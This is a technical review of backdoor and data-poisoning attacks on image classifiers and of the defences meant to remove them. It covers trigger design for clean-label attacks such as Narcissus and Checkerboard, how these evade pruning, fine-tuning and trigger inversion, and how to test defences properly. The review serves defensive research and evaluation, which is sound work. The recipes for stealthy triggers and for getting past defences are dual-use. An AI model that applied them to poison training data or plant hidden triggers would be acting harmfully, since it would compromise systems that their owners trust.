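# Backdoor attacks built on flat loss regions and entangled features, and how to test defences against them

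## Backdoors and the two assumptions behind removing them

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern or alteration, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects, so an ordinary accuracy test does not detect the backdoor. Most research on backdoors concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes.

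The owner of a suspect model may lack the data or computing power to train a replacement. The alternative is purification, which means repairing the model so that the backdoor no longer works. Researchers have proposed many purification methods since 2018, and several work very well against the early attacks. Most of them rely on two assumptions about what a backdoor looks like inside a network, and a newer group of attacks is designed to violate those assumptions.

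### A simple backdoor and how to measure it

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the field its standard example in *BadNets*. They first used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied a random portion of the training images, brightened one or a few pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, labelled each copy as a different digit, and trained a network on the originals and copies together. That corner is always dark in genuine MNIST images, so the bright pixels always predict the false label, and the network learns this rule as well as how to read digits. The bright pixels are called the trigger, and the digit the attacker wants the network to output is called the target class.

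Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. If f is the model, T(x) the image x with the trigger added, y the true class and t the target class, then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x)=y], \qquad \text{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x))=t \mid y\neq t].$$

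Without the condition at the end, a model with no backdoor would show an ASR of about 10% on a dataset of ten equally common classes, because it recognises the target class's own images. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) leave this condition out of their formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*.

An attacker wants a high ASR and high clean accuracy, while a defender wants to push the ASR towards zero without losing clean accuracy. On MNIST, Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of making a network classify one digit as another. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, and at most 0.09% of triggered images received a label other than the one the attacker had chosen. They also tested American road signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network classified 90.3%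 of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average clean accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the honestly trained network. It also misclassified a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note on it.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced a trigger that covers the whole image, unlike the small, fixed-position trigger in BadNets. Later work calls this attack Blend. It mixes a fixed pattern k, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, into an image x to give αk + (1 − α)x, where a small α makes the pattern hard to see. The attacker can use a small α in the training images, where a person might notice the pattern, and a larger α at test time. The ASR exceeded 80% with 115 poisoned photographs in a face-recognition training set of around 600,000.

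MNIST is a toy problem, and later work mostly reports results on harder collections:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships, birds and cars.
- GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has photographs of 43 kinds of road sign.
- Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of objects and animals at 64 by 64 pixels.
- ImageNet subsets take some of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, often 100 or 200, usually at a higher resolution than Tiny-ImageNet.

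In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% used a small dataset, MNIST or CIFAR-10, while about 20% used the full ImageNet.

### What the attacker can touch

BadNets and Blend are dirty-label attacks, meaning the poisoned training images carry false labels. Someone inspecting the data could notice them, since a stop sign labelled as a speed limit is plainly wrong. In a clean-label attack, every altered training example keeps its correct label, so the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. This makes the attack harder, because a network can learn to label a picture of a dog as "dog" from its ordinary features without learning the trigger. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) used small misleading pixel changes or a generative model to make the chosen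 images hard to classify, so that the trigger became easier to learn than the ordinary features. Narcissus, a later clean-label attack, makes the trigger out of features of the target class.

Attackers also differ in how much of the process they control. A data-only attacker can alter some training examples but cannot control how the victim trains. A supply-chain attacker trains the model or edits its weights, then gives it to the victim. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts 20 attacks this way. Twelve require control of only the data, seven require control of the training, and one is in both groups. BadNets, Blend and the label-consistent attack are in the data-only group, and Narcissus belongs there too.

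The BadNets recipe requires only poisoned data, but Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker trains the model. They sometimes adjusted the training settings to make the attack work, which an attacker who controls only the data could not do.

A supply-chain attacker can mount every data-only attack, and can also add a term to the training objective that pulls the network's internal representation of triggered images towards that of clean ones. Other options are to change selected weights by hand, or to prune and retrain during training so that no neuron stands out, as in the Grond attack of *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A victim who trained on poisoned data can still inspect that data, while one who downloaded a poisoned model has the weights and, in the usual test set-up, a small set of clean images. A backdoor that survives purification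 when the attacker controlled the training is therefore weak evidence of what poisoned images alone could achieve.

### Four kinds of defence

**Dataset filtering** removes poisoned examples from a training set, so a buyer who receives only a finished model cannot use it. Many filters run each image through a network, record its internal representation, and look within each class for a group that sits apart from the rest. These filters depend on latent separability, the tendency of poisoned and clean examples to form distinct clusters in that representation.

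**Trigger inversion** tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model so that the defender can train the model to ignore it. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) introduced the original method. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images from all other classes to that class. The attacker's trigger already does this for the target class, so the patch found for that class need be no larger than the trigger, while patches for the other classes should be much larger. If one class needs an abnormally small patch, Neural Cleanse flags it as the target.

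BTI-DBF, a more recent inversion method, first learns a mask that divides the network's internal features into a benign part and a backdoor part. It then looks for a trigger that changes only the backdoor part. Both steps can fail. *BAN* (2024) points out that nothing limits the size of the mask, so every feature can end up classed as benign. *REFINE* (2025) reports that BTI-DBF recovers the BadNets patch well but recovers a pattern for Blend that differs greatly from the real one.

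**Pruning** deletes the neurons, or the channels (groups of neurons that share a filter), that seem to carry the backdoor. The methods differ mainly in how they pick them:

- Fine-Pruning, by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, deletes the neurons that respond least to clean images and then fine-tunes what is left.
- ANP, by Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looks for neurons whose weights need only a small worst-case change to cause errors. Under such changes, backdoored networks tend to output the target class even when no trigger is present.
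- CLP, by Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, needs no images at all. It calculates from the weights an upper bound on how sharply each channel can react to a change in the input, and deletes the outliers in each layer.

**Fine-tuning** continues the training on a small clean dataset, in the hope that the model forgets the backdoor. Plain fine-tuning is the usual baseline, and four variants recur in the literature:

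- NAD, from *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), uses a second network as a teacher and trains the suspect model to match where the teacher's attention falls in each image.
- I-BAU, by Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, searches for the single perturbation that does most damage across all the clean images, trains the model to resist it, and repeats.
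- FST, by Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, restarts the final layer from random weights and penalises any return towards the old ones, which forces the features underneath to shift.
- FT-SAM, from *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), fine-tunes with sharpness-aware minimisation in order to shrink neurons with unusually large weights.

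I-BAU overlaps with trigger inversion, and its objective shows how. With clean images $x_i$, true labels $y_i$, loss L and model weights θ, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner part of I-BAU finds a single stand-in trigger δ, of size at most C, to use on every image, and the outer part repairs the model against it. Unlike Neural Cleanse, I-BAU does not need to know or guess the target class.

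Against simple attacks, some of these methods come close to solving the problem. Wu and Wang gave several defences 500 clean images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and averaged the results over five runs. All figures are percentages:

| Defence | BadNets: clean accuracy | BadNets: ASR | Blend: clean accuracy | Blend: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.73 | 99.97 | 94.82 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 90.48 | 11.70 | 92.12 | 47.17 |
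| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 87.23 | 2.95 | 88.98 | 10.20 |
| Fine-Pruning | 92.18 | 5.34 | 92.40 | 65.39 |
| ANP | 90.20 | 0.45 | 93.44 | 0.46 |

Blend is clearly the harder backdoor to remove with every defence except ANP. Stronger fine-tuning removes more of either backdoor, but lowers clean accuracy by about six points.

### Separate and fragile

The first assumption is that the backdoor is separate from normal behaviour, so a defender can find and remove it. Depending on the defence, this separation may be between clusters of training examples, sets of features or sets of neurons. The evidence for it goes back to the first attacks. In the road-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that fired if and only if the trigger was present. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in face and speech recognition, and suggested that the backdoor used spare neurons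 that the network did not need for its ordinary task. When they deleted the neurons that were quiet on clean inputs, the ASR fell from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on road signs, while clean accuracy fell by about four points.

Attackers have also found separateness hard to avoid. Xu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 17 defences, including attacks designed to hide the trigger in the image or in the internal representation. Those attacks still left prominent backdoor neurons in the weights, and defences that examine the weights could remove them.

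Ordinary training tends to produce this separation but doesn't guarantee it. In the same 2018 work, Liu and colleagues built an attack that confined the backdoor to neurons that clean inputs also use, and left the remaining neurons in place as decoys. On the face-recognition task, pruning reduced clean accuracy to below 23% before it lowered the ASR. Simple attacks can also entangle backdoor and clean features. Min and colleagues found that Blend produces well-separated features when the attacker poisons 10% of the training set, but entangled ones at 1%. At 1%, plain fine-tuning left the ASR at 99.8% for BadNets and 82.4% for Blend.

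More recently, *Checkerboard* (2026) tested a clean-label trigger that covers the whole image, and BTI-DBF could not reconstruct it. The paper suggests that BTI-DBF needs the trigger and the clean content to be in different places, and that FT-SAM likewise needs the backdoor to be in a few dominant weights. Both explanations are plausible, but they are interpretations of the failures, not measurements.

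The second assumption is that a modest change to the weights will break the backdoor. Clean data contains no triggered examples, so fine-tuning on it should not reinforce the backdoor. The fine-tuning rows in the table fit this assumption, but early results were mixed. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models, the ASR dropped to 0% on faces, but only to 44% on speech and 92% on road signs.

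Their explanation puts the two assumptions in tension. A neuron that does not activate on clean images receives no training signal from them, so fine-tuning does not change its weights. A backdoor in entirely separate neurons is thus easy to prune but hard to fine-tune away, which is why Fine-Pruning does both. If this explanation were complete, the attack that shares neurons with normal behaviour should be easier to fine-tune away. On road signs it was, with an ASR of 42% after fine-tuning, compared with 92% for the ordinary attack. On speech it was slightly harder to remove, at 52% compared with 44%.

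Liu and colleagues also saw how an attacker might directly make a backdoor less fragile. A supply-chain attacker chooses the weights from which fine-tuning starts. If those weights lie close to a point where the loss on clean data is low and the backdoor still works, fine-tuning may settle there. They could not rule out such starting points, and suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise must erase any backdoor, since in the limit it amounts to training from scratch, but how much is enough was an open question.

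Later attacks target one or both assumptions. Narcissus weakens separateness by building its trigger from features that the model needs for the target class, and other attacks do so by mixing trigger and benign signals inside the network. Spreading the backdoor over many neurons leaves no small group to prune. Attacks on fragility search for a region of weights where the backdoor keeps working as fine-tuning changes the weights. Some designs combine this with shared features, so that the defender can't isolate the backdoor or easily remove it by fine-tuning.

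## Clean-label triggers made from the target class's own features

A simple patch almost stops working when the attacker can't change labels. Turner and colleagues tried the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 training images. Even when they put the patch on 1,250 images of the target class, the attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes.

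In a clean-label attack, once the network classifies a poisoned picture of a bird correctly from its wings and feathers, the loss on that picture is close to zero, so learning the patch can reduce it very little. In a dirty-label attack, the same patch is on a picture of a ship labelled "bird", and only the patch predicts that label.

### Earlier ways round the problem

Turner and colleagues weakened the competing features by changing pixels in bird images so that a separately trained classifier misclassified them but a person would still recognise a bird. With 75 such images, the ASR exceeded 50% for half of the classes. The loss on the poisoned images with the trigger removed stayed high throughout training, which is direct evidence that the network was relying on the trigger. Destroying the poisoned images with heavy random noise lowered the ASR. They attribute this to the network learning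 to use the trigger only when other evidence is absent, whereas a ship with the trigger added at test time still looks like a ship.

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the trigger out of the training data altogether. They took an image $x_t$ of the target class and an image $\tilde{s}$ of another class with the trigger patch on it. They then searched for a poisoned image z that looks like $x_t$ but produces nearly the same internal features as $\tilde{s}$:

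$$\min_{z}\ \|\phi(z)-\phi(\tilde{s})\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z-x_t\|_\infty<\varepsilon.$$

Here φ is the output of an inner layer of a network, and the constraint limits how much any pixel value can change. A classifier that learns to label z as a bird will tend to label the triggered ship as a bird too, because the two have similar features. In the main experiments, the victim took a pretrained network and trained it to tell two ImageNet classes apart, with 100 poisoned images added to 800 clean ones of the target class. A trigger covering less than 2% of the image cut accuracy on unseen images from 98% to 40%. But the attacker must know φ in advance, and the method fails if the victim trains a network from scratch.

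Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, solved that problem by targeting the training updates. Training moves the weights in a direction given by the gradient of the loss. Souri and colleagues chose small pixel changes δ so that the gradient from the correctly labelled poisoned images points the same way as the gradient the attacker would like, which is the one that teaches the network to assign triggered images to the target class:

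$$\min_{\delta}\ 1-\frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\cdot\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}}{\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\|\,\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}\|}.$$

On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 85.27% with 500 poisoned images, but only 24.71% with 50. Both figures are for test images from a single source class, the only one the attack is designed to redirect.

All three attacks require more data than the attacker can always get:

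| Attack | How it makes the network learn the trigger | What the attacker needs | Test images it redirects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | Makes poisoned images hard to classify from their ordinary features | A classifier or generative model trained on several classes | All other classes |
| Hidden trigger | Gives poisoned images the internal features of triggered ones | Source-class images and the feature extractor the victim will use | One source class |
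| Sleeper Agent | Makes poisoned images produce the weight updates the attacker wants | A surrogate trained on data from all classes | One source class |

The requirement is not always strict. Turner and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who used a different dataset with the same ten classes and a different kind of network. The attack still worked, though less well. But someone who contributes their own photographs to a face-recognition dataset may not know who else is in it, and so may be unable to build a substitute dataset with the same classes.

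### How Narcissus makes its trigger

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, argued that these attacks share a weakness: they choose a trigger arbitrarily and then have to force an association between it and the target class. Narcissus calculates the trigger from the target class instead. Let $D_t$ be a set of images of the target class t, f a classifier and L its loss. The trigger is the solution of

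$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{x\in D_t} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big).$$

The same δ goes on every image, and the bound limits the change in each pixel value to ε. In the main experiments, ε was 16 on the usual 0–255 scale. The sum covers only images of the target class, most of which a good classifier already gets right. The optimisation therefore searches for a pattern that makes a bird image even more recognisable as a bird. The attacker adds this pattern to a few target-class images and leaves their labels unchanged.

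The victim's model would be the ideal f, but it doesn't exist until the victim has trained on the poisoned data. The attacker therefore trains a surrogate model on public images for a related task, then briefly fine-tunes it on the target class. Zeng and colleagues trained the surrogate on Tiny-ImageNet for the attack on CIFAR-10, and on CelebA, a set of faces, for the attack on PubFig, which contains photographs of 83 public figures. The paper describes Narcissus as requiring knowledge of target-class data only, which is true of the victim's dataset, but the attacker also needs this public data. The attack still works without fine-tuning, though skipping it reduced the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 97.36% to 85.88%.

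Zeng and colleagues say the trigger is strong because it points "inward". To make a classifier mistake a ship for a bird, an attacker normally has to push the picture across the boundary between ships and birds, whose position depends on both classes. The Narcissus optimisation starts with bird pictures and pushes them further into the bird class. The trigger's direction should then depend mainly on where the bird pictures lie, and much less on the victim model's other classes. This would explain why a surrogate model trained without those classes works.

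Zeng and colleagues' transfer tests fit this account. They tried all nine pairings of three network architectures as surrogate and victim, and the ASR ranged from 82.05% to 100%. Matching the victim's architecture gave no particular advantage. Against a ResNet-18 victim, a ResNet-18 surrogate gave 97.36% and a GoogLeNet surrogate gave 99.50%. GoogLeNet was also the most accurate classifier of the three, and they suggest that a better classifier extracts better class features for the trigger. But transfer is weak evidence for the inward geometry in particular, since ordinary adversarial perturbations often transfer between networks too, and Turner and colleagues relied on that transfer.

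The reasoning behind the label-consistent attack suggests that Narcissus should fail. If a network ignores the trigger when a picture is easy to classify, making the picture even easier to classify should weaken the attack. Yu and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error of a clean-label backdoor, which *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) restates. One condition for a tight bound is that a clean model gives *low* probability to the target class on target-class images with the trigger added. Narcissus raises that probability. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an attack's error can be far below an upper bound, but it means the theorem doesn't explain why Narcissus works. Zeng and colleagues think that a network needs fewer examples to associate a trigger with a class when the two are already aligned, but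 they leave a theoretical explanation to future work.

At test time, the attacker makes the trigger stronger, as in Blend. Zeng and colleagues multiplied it by three, to a maximum change of 48 out of 255. Turner and colleagues had also strengthened their trigger at test time. Wherever the faint version had an ASR above 20%, the fully visible version raised it to nearly 100%. The multiplication seems to matter a lot for Narcissus. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues reran Narcissus without it for *COMBAT*, a 2024 paper on a later attack, and measured an ASR of 47.86% with 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. They also used a different target class, so the multiplication may not explain the whole gap.

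### The original results

Zeng and colleagues tested one target class in each of three datasets and averaged three runs. The victim trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with standard data augmentation (random crops, flips or rotations), which can make triggers harder to learn. All figures except the numbers of images are percentages, and the arrows run from an honestly trained model to the poisoned one:

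| | CIFAR-10 | PubFig | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 25 of 50,000 | 3 of 12,454 | 50 of 100,000 |
| Target class | Bird | Miley Cyrus | Bullfrog |
| Narcissus ASR | 97.36 | 99.89 | 85.81 |
| Best clean-label rival's ASR | 6.00* | 1.55 | 4.00* |
| Overall clean accuracy | 95.59 → 95.20 | 93.64 → 93.28 | 64.82 → 64.65 |
| Clean accuracy on the target class | 93.60 → 94.10 | 96.87 → 95.62 | 70.00 → 70.00 |

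\* Sleeper Agent, measured on one source class only.

These results are strong for so few images. BadNets reached 88.12% and Blend 77.99% with the same 25 CIFAR-10 images, but only by using false labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, neither reached 1% even with false labels.

The comparison is better evidence of how few images Narcissus needs than of how well the other attacks can work. In its own paper, Sleeper Agent was weak with 50 images and strong with 500. The other attacks did have the advantage of data from every class. Their test-time patches could also change a pixel by the full 255, though over a small area, while the Narcissus trigger covers the whole image.

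Accuracy on the target class deserves its own row because a clean-label attack poisons only that class. If many training pictures of birds carry the trigger, the network may come to depend on the trigger and do worse on birds without it. A defender could notice this by comparing accuracy across classes. Zeng and colleagues found that clean-label versions of BadNets and Blend, and the label-consistent attack, could exceed 90% ASR on CIFAR-10 if they poisoned 70% of the target class. Accuracy on that class then fell from 94% to about 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%. Narcissus poisoned 0.5% of the class and caused no such drop.

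A fainter trigger, with pixel changes of at most 2 out of 255 during training, still reached an average ASR of about 30% on CIFAR-10, although it varied considerably between runs. Zeng and colleagues also designed a small square version of the trigger and displayed it on a phone in front of a camera. It caused the misclassification, while a white square and random noise did not. They present this as a video demonstration and give no success rate.

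### The original defence tests

For the purification tests, Zeng and colleagues used a poisoned CIFAR-10 model with 95.34% clean accuracy and 97.10% ASR. They gave the defences 5,000 clean images, far more than the 500 used in many other studies.

Neural Cleanse flagged no class. The Narcissus trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, not a small patch. The patterns Neural Cleanse found for the other classes also covered the whole image, so the target class did not stand out.

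Fine-Pruning with 1,000 of the clean images left the attack success rate between 90.8% and 96.5%, depending on the settings, and clean accuracy between 94.1% and 95.0%. More aggressive fine-tuning reduced the model to random guessing. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the trigger activates the same neurons as real birds, in which case pruning the neurons least active on clean images would miss it, but they did not measure the overlap.

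I-BAU did better. It was a demanding test because Yi Zeng is the lead author of both I-BAU and Narcissus. One round of I-BAU removes most earlier attacks, but Narcissus kept some of its effect after 100 rounds, and the ASR fluctuated throughout. I-BAU's perturbations began to resemble objects from the training classes, and the version that produced the clearest objects also lost the most clean accuracy. Zeng and colleagues concluded that removing the trigger must reduce accuracy, but results from one unstable defence are not enough to establish that.

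Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) works during training. It assumes that networks learn poisoned images unusually fast, so it isolates the images with the lowest loss early on and later trains the network to unlearn them. With 25 Narcissus images in the training set, ABL isolated about 500 images, none of them poisoned, and the final ASR was 98.47%. With 250, it isolated three of the poisoned images, and the ASR was 100%. ABL failed because the poisoned and clean images had losses of similar size, as Zeng and colleagues found. Unlearning the wrong images also reduced accuracy, which was 85.46% after ABL on an unpoisoned dataset but 75.31% on the one with 250 poisoned images.

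Natural images consist mostly of low spatial frequencies, meaning gradual changes across the picture, while the Narcissus trigger contains a lot of fine, rapidly varying detail. A defence that looks for such detail initially caught 100% of the images with the standard trigger.

The attacker can respond by restricting the optimisation to low-frequency triggers. Against these triggers, the detector caught 58.96% of the poisoned images. Zeng and colleagues report a 90.30% ASR for this version, but it used 400 poisoned images (0.8% of the training set) instead of 25, and clean accuracy fell to 93.16%. Filtering out 59% of the 400 images would leave about 164. They did not test whether that would be enough to plant the backdoor.

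### Backdoor or universal adversarial perturbation?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a model trained on unpoisoned data give the wrong answer. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change that does this for most inputs. Attackers can calculate such changes without altering the training data, so a "trigger" of this kind would not be evidence of poisoning.

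The Narcissus trigger is close to a universal adversarial perturbation. To compute such a perturbation towards the class "bird", an attacker would minimise the same loss as Narcissus, with the same bound on δ, over pictures of ships, cars and dogs. Narcissus uses only pictures of birds. Zeng and colleagues expect the resulting pattern to push *any* input towards the target class. If the push is strong enough, a clean model will also assign triggered inputs to that class. Tripling the trigger's amplitude at test time makes this more likely.

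An evaluator can measure how much the poison contributes to the attack success rate (ASR) by training a second model on the same data without the poison and applying the same trigger at the same test-time strength. If the ASR is 97% on the poisoned model and 1% on the unpoisoned one, the poison caused almost all of the behaviour, and the attack is a true backdoor. If the unpoisoned model's ASR is 95%, the poison added only two points, and the trigger mainly exploits a weakness that the model would have had anyway. Even if purification removed everything the poison added, the model in the second case would still have an ASR of about 95%, and an evaluator who expected zero would wrongly conclude that the defence had failed.

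The Narcissus paper may report this figure. Its main results include a column for a clean model, with ASRs of 0.44% on CIFAR-10, 0.00% on PubFig and 0.13% on Tiny-ImageNet. If these were measured with the Narcissus trigger at full test strength, they show that the attack is a backdoor. But the paper does not say which trigger it used for this column, which is listed alongside results for eight attacks with different triggers. The 0.44% also appears in the comparison of low-frequency triggers.

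The numbers are also about what one would expect with no trigger. The clean CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 4.41% of images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 0.5% of images from other classes would be classified as "bird". The same calculation gives about 0.1% for PubFig and 0.2% for Tiny-ImageNet. A trigger that has no effect on a clean model would produce the same figures, so the column doesn't show whether the trigger was applied. In the ABL experiment, where Zeng and colleagues trained a model on unpoisoned data, they list its ASR as not applicable.

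Indirect evidence suggests that Narcissus creates a real backdoor. In *Wicked Oddities* (2024), Narcissus with 25 poisoned images had an attack success rate of 13.06% when the attacker placed the trigger on easy images, 56.16% on random images and 89.65% on hard images. A perturbation that worked without any poisoning would not depend so heavily on that choice. This doesn't replace the missing control, since the strength of a clean model's response could vary with the target class, the dataset and the test-time multiplication.

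The concern is a practical one, as COMBAT demonstrates. Huynh and colleagues trained a small network to generate a trigger for each image, alternating with the training of a surrogate on the poisoned data. When they rewarded the generator only for a high ASR and a faint trigger, it learned to produce adversarial perturbations. They therefore added a third term to the objective. With G(x) the triggered image, f the surrogate, h a clean classifier, y the true label and t the target class, the generator minimises

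$$\sum_{(x,y)} \Big[L\big(f(G(x)),t\big)+\lambda_1\|\text{trigger}\|_2+\lambda_2\,L\big(h(G(x)),y\big)\Big].$$

The last term penalises any trigger that makes the clean classifier give a wrong answer. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10, in percent, with and without this term:

| Victim network | Without the term: unpoisoned | Without the term: poisoned | With the term: unpoisoned | With the term: poisoned |
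|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18 | 91.29 | 94.72 | 6.60 | 97.73 |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.54 | 93.91 | 13.66 | 98.70 |
| VGG13 | 79.81 | 93.17 | 4.61 | 97.10 |

Without the last term, poisoning 2,500 images added just over three points on the first network. Anyone who looked only at the poisoned models would have thought both versions were successful backdoors. The same may not be true of Narcissus, because the COMBAT generator trains on images from all classes, which makes an adversarial solution easier to find.

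The more a trigger resembles the features a clean model uses to recognise birds, the more that model should respond to it. A trigger made entirely of such features would be a universal perturbation. The COMBAT term instead favours triggers that don't affect a clean model, and the ASR on poisoned models rose slightly when it was added. If Narcissus is a true backdoor, its trigger must be close enough to the target class for the victim model to learn it from 25 images, but too weak to change the predictions of a model that has never trained on it.

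COMBAT needs data from every class, as the older attacks did. Xiang and colleagues found that its attack success rate drops when the attacker poisons images from a generative model. They got better results by placing the trigger in the generator's internal representation of the image.

### A trigger with no class features

*Checkerboard* most seriously challenges the idea that a strong clean-label trigger has to come from the target class. Its trigger slightly lightens and darkens alternate pixels in a checkerboard pattern. The attacker needs target-class images to put the pattern on, but can design it without any images, surrogate model or optimisation. Creating the poisoned images took less than 0.1 seconds, while Narcissus, COMBAT and similar attacks generally took about 1,000 to 100,000 seconds.

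The design starts from the question of which faint pattern would stand out most from the normal variation in photographs. If Σ is the covariance matrix of natural images, which describes how their pixel values vary together, the measure to maximise is $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. It is large when δ changes an image in a way that photographs rarely vary. Estimating Σ would take data, so the paper substitutes a general fact: neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. With one brightness change $g_i$ between −1 and 1 for each pixel, and positive constants λ and β, the problem becomes

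$$\max_{g}\ \lambda\sum_{i,j\ \text{neighbours}}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2.$$

The squared difference between two neighbours is at most 4, which occurs when one is 1 and the other is −1. A chessboard pattern reaches this maximum for every horizontal and vertical pair at once, so it gets the highest possible score. The only other pattern that scores as high is the same chessboard with its colours swapped.

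With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and pixel changes of at most 10 out of 255, the ASR was 95.72% without strengthening the trigger at test time. A single poisoned image gave an ASR of 74.41%. The average ASR over all ten CIFAR-10 target classes was 93.04%, using the same pattern each time. Vision transformers trained from scratch were more resistant, with ASRs of 50.23% and 35.77% for 20 poisoned images.

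The paper also includes the control that is missing for Narcissus, a test of the same trigger on unpoisoned models. The ASR there was 5.20% on CIFAR-10 and below 0.1% on the other three datasets, so Checkerboard is clearly a backdoor.

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the attack needed 520 poisoned images, 40% of the target class, to reach an ASR of 83.76%. But the paper reports only overall accuracy. If accuracy on one of the 100 classes fell by ten points, overall accuracy would fall by about 0.1 points, so the loss that Zeng and colleagues warned about could easily go unnoticed.

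A strong clean-label attack therefore doesn't need features derived from the target class. The usual explanation for why arbitrary triggers fail also needs correcting, because networks learn a chessboard pattern even though it has nothing to do with birds and a poisoned picture of a bird is easy to classify without it. They seem to learn it because it is consistent and unlike anything in natural images. Random noise of the same strength had an ASR of only 0.64%, and a chessboard with squares two pixels wide had 33.93%. However, the measure of distinctiveness does not fully predict success. When the researchers estimated Σ from the CIFAR-10 images and let the three colour channels vary separately, the pattern's ASR was 10.23%. Forcing the channels to change together raised it to 93.48%.

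A pattern this fine is easy to filter out. Moderate blurring cut the ASR on CIFAR-10 to 0.67% and left clean accuracy at 93.08%, about 1.5 points lower than before. JPEG compression at medium quality was just as effective. The attacker can adapt by using the coarser chessboard and poisoning 100 images instead of 20. This restored the ASR under the same blurring to 70.84%, or to 99.84% with a doubled trigger at test time. The low-frequency version of Narcissus also needs more poisoned images, but its trigger is harder to filter out.

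Checkerboard also weakens the case that Narcissus resists defences *because* its trigger consists of class features. Neural Cleanse did not flag the Checkerboard model either, and ABL left its ASR at 97.63%, again because the poisoned images did not have unusually low losses. ANP, which prunes sensitive neurons, left it at 95.51%. COMBAT also evaded Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning, with a trigger that clean models mostly ignore. All three attacks spread a faint pattern over the whole image, which is enough to explain why Neural Cleanse failed, and Narcissus and Checkerboard both work with so few poisoned images that ABL has little to detect. Among the original tests, only I-BAU points specifically to class features, because the perturbations it generated came to resemble real objects as clean accuracy fell.

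## What it means for trigger and benign features to be entangled

Researchers call a backdoor entangled when what the network uses to recognise the trigger overlaps with what it uses for normal classification. They look for this overlap among the training examples, in the trigger itself, and in the network's neurons. A backdoor can have one kind of overlap without the others, so a defence that fails against one entangled backdoor may work well against another.

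### Three kinds of overlap

Dataset filtering becomes harder when poisoned and clean examples have overlapping representations. If the target class is "bird", the representations overlap when poisoned pictures labelled "bird" and genuine pictures of birds produce similar values in the network's last hidden layer. To test for this, an evaluator who knows which examples are poisoned trains a network on the dataset and measures how well those values separate the two groups. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduces Adap-Blend, an attack that makes the groups hard to separate. Its trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, as in Blend, and has no connection to the target class.

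The trigger may also resemble features of the target class, as in Narcissus. One can test for this by adding the trigger to the inputs of a model trained only on clean data. If the model becomes more likely to predict the target class, the trigger already acts as evidence for that class. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports the clean model's attack success rate (ASR) for several attacks on CIFAR-10. The ASR was 0.38% for the Blend trigger but 25.10% for SIBA, an attack with a sparse, nearly invisible trigger. Yet a standard filter found 99.84% of SIBA's poisoned examples, so a trigger can resemble the target class to a model without hiding the examples that carry it.

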